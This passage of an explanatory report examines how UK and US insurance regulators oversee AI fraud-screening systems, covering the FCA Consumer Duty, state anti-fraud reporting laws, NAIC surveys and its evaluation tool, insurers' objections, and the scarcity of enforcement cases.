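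### The Consumer Duty in the UK

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, regulates AI fraud screens mainly through its general rules, including the Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023. It has no separate rules for these screens. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and give them adequate support. An insurer that knew its screen left hundreds of honest customers without a car for weeks would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

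The Duty also requires firms to monitor their customers' outcomes, including whether some groups get worse results than others. This is a better basis for testing a fraud screen than most of the American rules because it covers the effect on customers, whatever technology the insurer uses. An insurer could meet it by comparing how often it flags claims from each group that it later pays, and how long each group waits. But the FCA does not require this comparison or make insurers collect customers' ethnicity. The Duty generally protects only an insurer's own customers, so a crash victim who claims against another driver's insurer may not benefit.

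The FCA's claims-handling reviews have examined delays and poor service more than fraud screening. Its 2025 review of home and travel insurers found weak oversight of outside contractors and flaws in the data some firms used to monitor customers' outcomes. An insurer with poor data on ordinary delays is unlikely to know how its fraud screen affects different groups. In September 2025, the consumer group Which? filed a formal "super-complaint" about home and travel insurance claims handling. In January 2026, a committee of MPs urged the FCA to publish guidance on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

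Customers cannot sue an insurer for damages solely because it breached the Consumer Duty. They can complain to the ombudsman, and the FCA can fine the insurer, order it to compensate customers or restrict its business.

### Duties to look for fraud

US insurers also face pressure from state anti-fraud laws to detect and report fraud. In New York, most insurers with at least 3,000 motor, health or workers' compensation policies must file a fraud prevention plan with the state. The plan must provide for a special investigation unit. Insurers must report a transaction within 30 days of determining that it appears fraudulent.

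California insurers must maintain a special investigation unit and train staff to recognise signs of fraud. Insurers have 60 days to report a claim they reasonably believe is fraudulent. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000 for each breach of the rules on investigation units, or $10,000 if wilful.

These laws do not require insurers to use AI or a claims network, but an insurer with several million claims a year can easily present software as part of a serious anti-fraud plan. It may also worry that examiners will ask why it missed an obvious fraud ring. No equivalent rule requires insurers to report how many honest customers they investigated.

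Insurers also have legal immunity for reports they make in good faith. New York's law, for example, protects them from civil liability unless they acted fraudulently or in bad faith. Without this protection, an insurer might not report a staged-crash ring for fear of a defamation suit from one member, and the ring could move on to another insurer.

But immunity means that an insurer risks little by making a doubtful report. An honest driver usually cannot sue over the report, and the state may penalise an insurer that fails to report a real fraudster. In Massachusetts, about one in 22 referrals reached prosecutors, which is consistent with insurers reporting many weak cases but does not prove it.

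The immunity covers the report but not a decision to refuse the claim, so the driver could still sue for the money due under her policy and perhaps for bad faith. It is less clear whether an insurer acts in good faith if it automatically reports every claim that scores above 90 without anyone reading the file. An insurer that knew most of those claims were honest would have a weaker defence than one that had never measured its errors, which gives insurers a reason not to test.

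Britain requires less reporting. Insurers must tell the FCA about significant frauds against them, but they have no general duty to report every suspicious claim to the police.

### NAIC's surveys of AI use

Of the 193 larger insurers in NAIC's motor survey, published in December 2022, 88% were using AI or machine learning, planning to, or exploring it, and 49% reported it for fraud detection. In its home insurance survey of 194 insurers, published in August 2023, the figures were 70% and 42%. Fraud detection was a more common use than rating in both surveys, even though most of the detailed testing rules concern pricing and underwriting.

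These figures are probably too low for 2026, since the companies answered before generative AI became widespread. They also count planned and experimental systems along with those in use, so they do not show how many policyholders insurers have scored for fraud.

The best figure on bias testing comes from an NAIC survey of 93 health insurers, published in May 2025. It found that 84% used AI or machine learning, but nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. The survey covered all kinds of health insurance models, not only fraud screens. Insurers also described their own practices, so a company that ran one crude test a year could report that it tested regularly. NAIC has not published a comparable figure for fraud screens in motor or home insurance.

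### Insurers' objections and the replies

Trade groups have heavily criticised the evaluation tool, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Cost is one of their concerns. An industry letter on the second draft, published by NAIC, called part of the request very broad and suggested that a separate privacy group might be better placed to handle the data exhibit. Listing every data source for every model could indeed take a large insurer months, and much of that information would have little to do with consumer harm.

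Regulators have answered some of this criticism. Under the fifth draft, they can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer's use of AI is limited or low-risk, and they can confine an examination to a single activity. For a fraud screen, asking how many flagged claims the insurer released, paid or refused would be cheaper and more useful. An insurer that already records the outcome of each investigation could count these without buying new data.

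In the 11 letters on NAIC's plan for outside vendors, interested parties raised concerns about duplication of existing state processes, uncertain confidentiality and demands that vendors certify things they could not control. The complaint about duplication is reasonable because the country has more than 50 separate insurance regulators. The evaluation tool partly addresses this by letting insurers refer to answers they have already given to any state, although each regulator can decide whether to accept them. States in the pilot also coordinated through regular calls to prevent duplicate requests, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*.

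Insurers also argue that they cannot test for racial bias because they don't hold data on race, and that collecting it would worry customers and create legal risks. Colorado's law partly addresses these concerns by not requiring insurers to ask customers their race. Consumer advocates reply that insurers can estimate race from names and addresses, as researchers did for US tax audits. The lack of recorded data therefore makes testing harder and less precise, but does not excuse insurers from testing.

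The Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group, has long criticised regulators for focusing on insurers' procedures instead of their results. Its director, Birny Birnbaum, has called for insurers to test for racial bias in claims settlement and anti-fraud work as well as pricing. The group's criticism of regulators applies to both the NAIC bulletin and the evaluation tool, since the quality of an insurer's documents does not show whether its fraud screen is fair. Documents are still useful, because an examiner needs to know that a screen exists before asking about its errors.

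Examiners will keep insurers' answers to the evaluation tool confidential as far as state law allows, which limits what consumer groups can check for themselves. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help fraudsters, but regulators could publish totals, such as the share of flagged claims that insurers eventually paid, without identifying any company.

### Enforcement

No insurance regulator in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to have publicly penalised an insurer for an inaccurate or discriminatory fraud screen. The closest cases concerned other parts of the process or were private lawsuits.

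In 2021, the US insurer Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its AI analyzed customers' claim videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues". After widespread criticism, it deleted the posts and denied that it rejected claims based on people's appearance. Customers sued, alleging that Lemonade had collected their facial data without proper consent, and the company agreed to pay $4 million to settle. The settlement did not establish whether the system worked or treated groups differently.

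In 2025 the FCA announced that about 270,000 drivers would receive roughly £200 million because insurers had paid too little for written-off or stolen cars. Some insurers had automatically deducted money for damage they assumed the cars already had. The FCA could respond similarly if a fraud screen systematically delayed honest claims, but it would first need to find the pattern. That may be harder than finding underpayments, because drivers can compare a payment with the price of a similar car but may never learn that a screen delayed their claim.

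Although there are no public penalties, regulators may still have acted. A state could have negotiated changes to a fraud screen without announcing them, and Exhibit C of NAIC's draft includes questions for insurers about informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans as well as fines.
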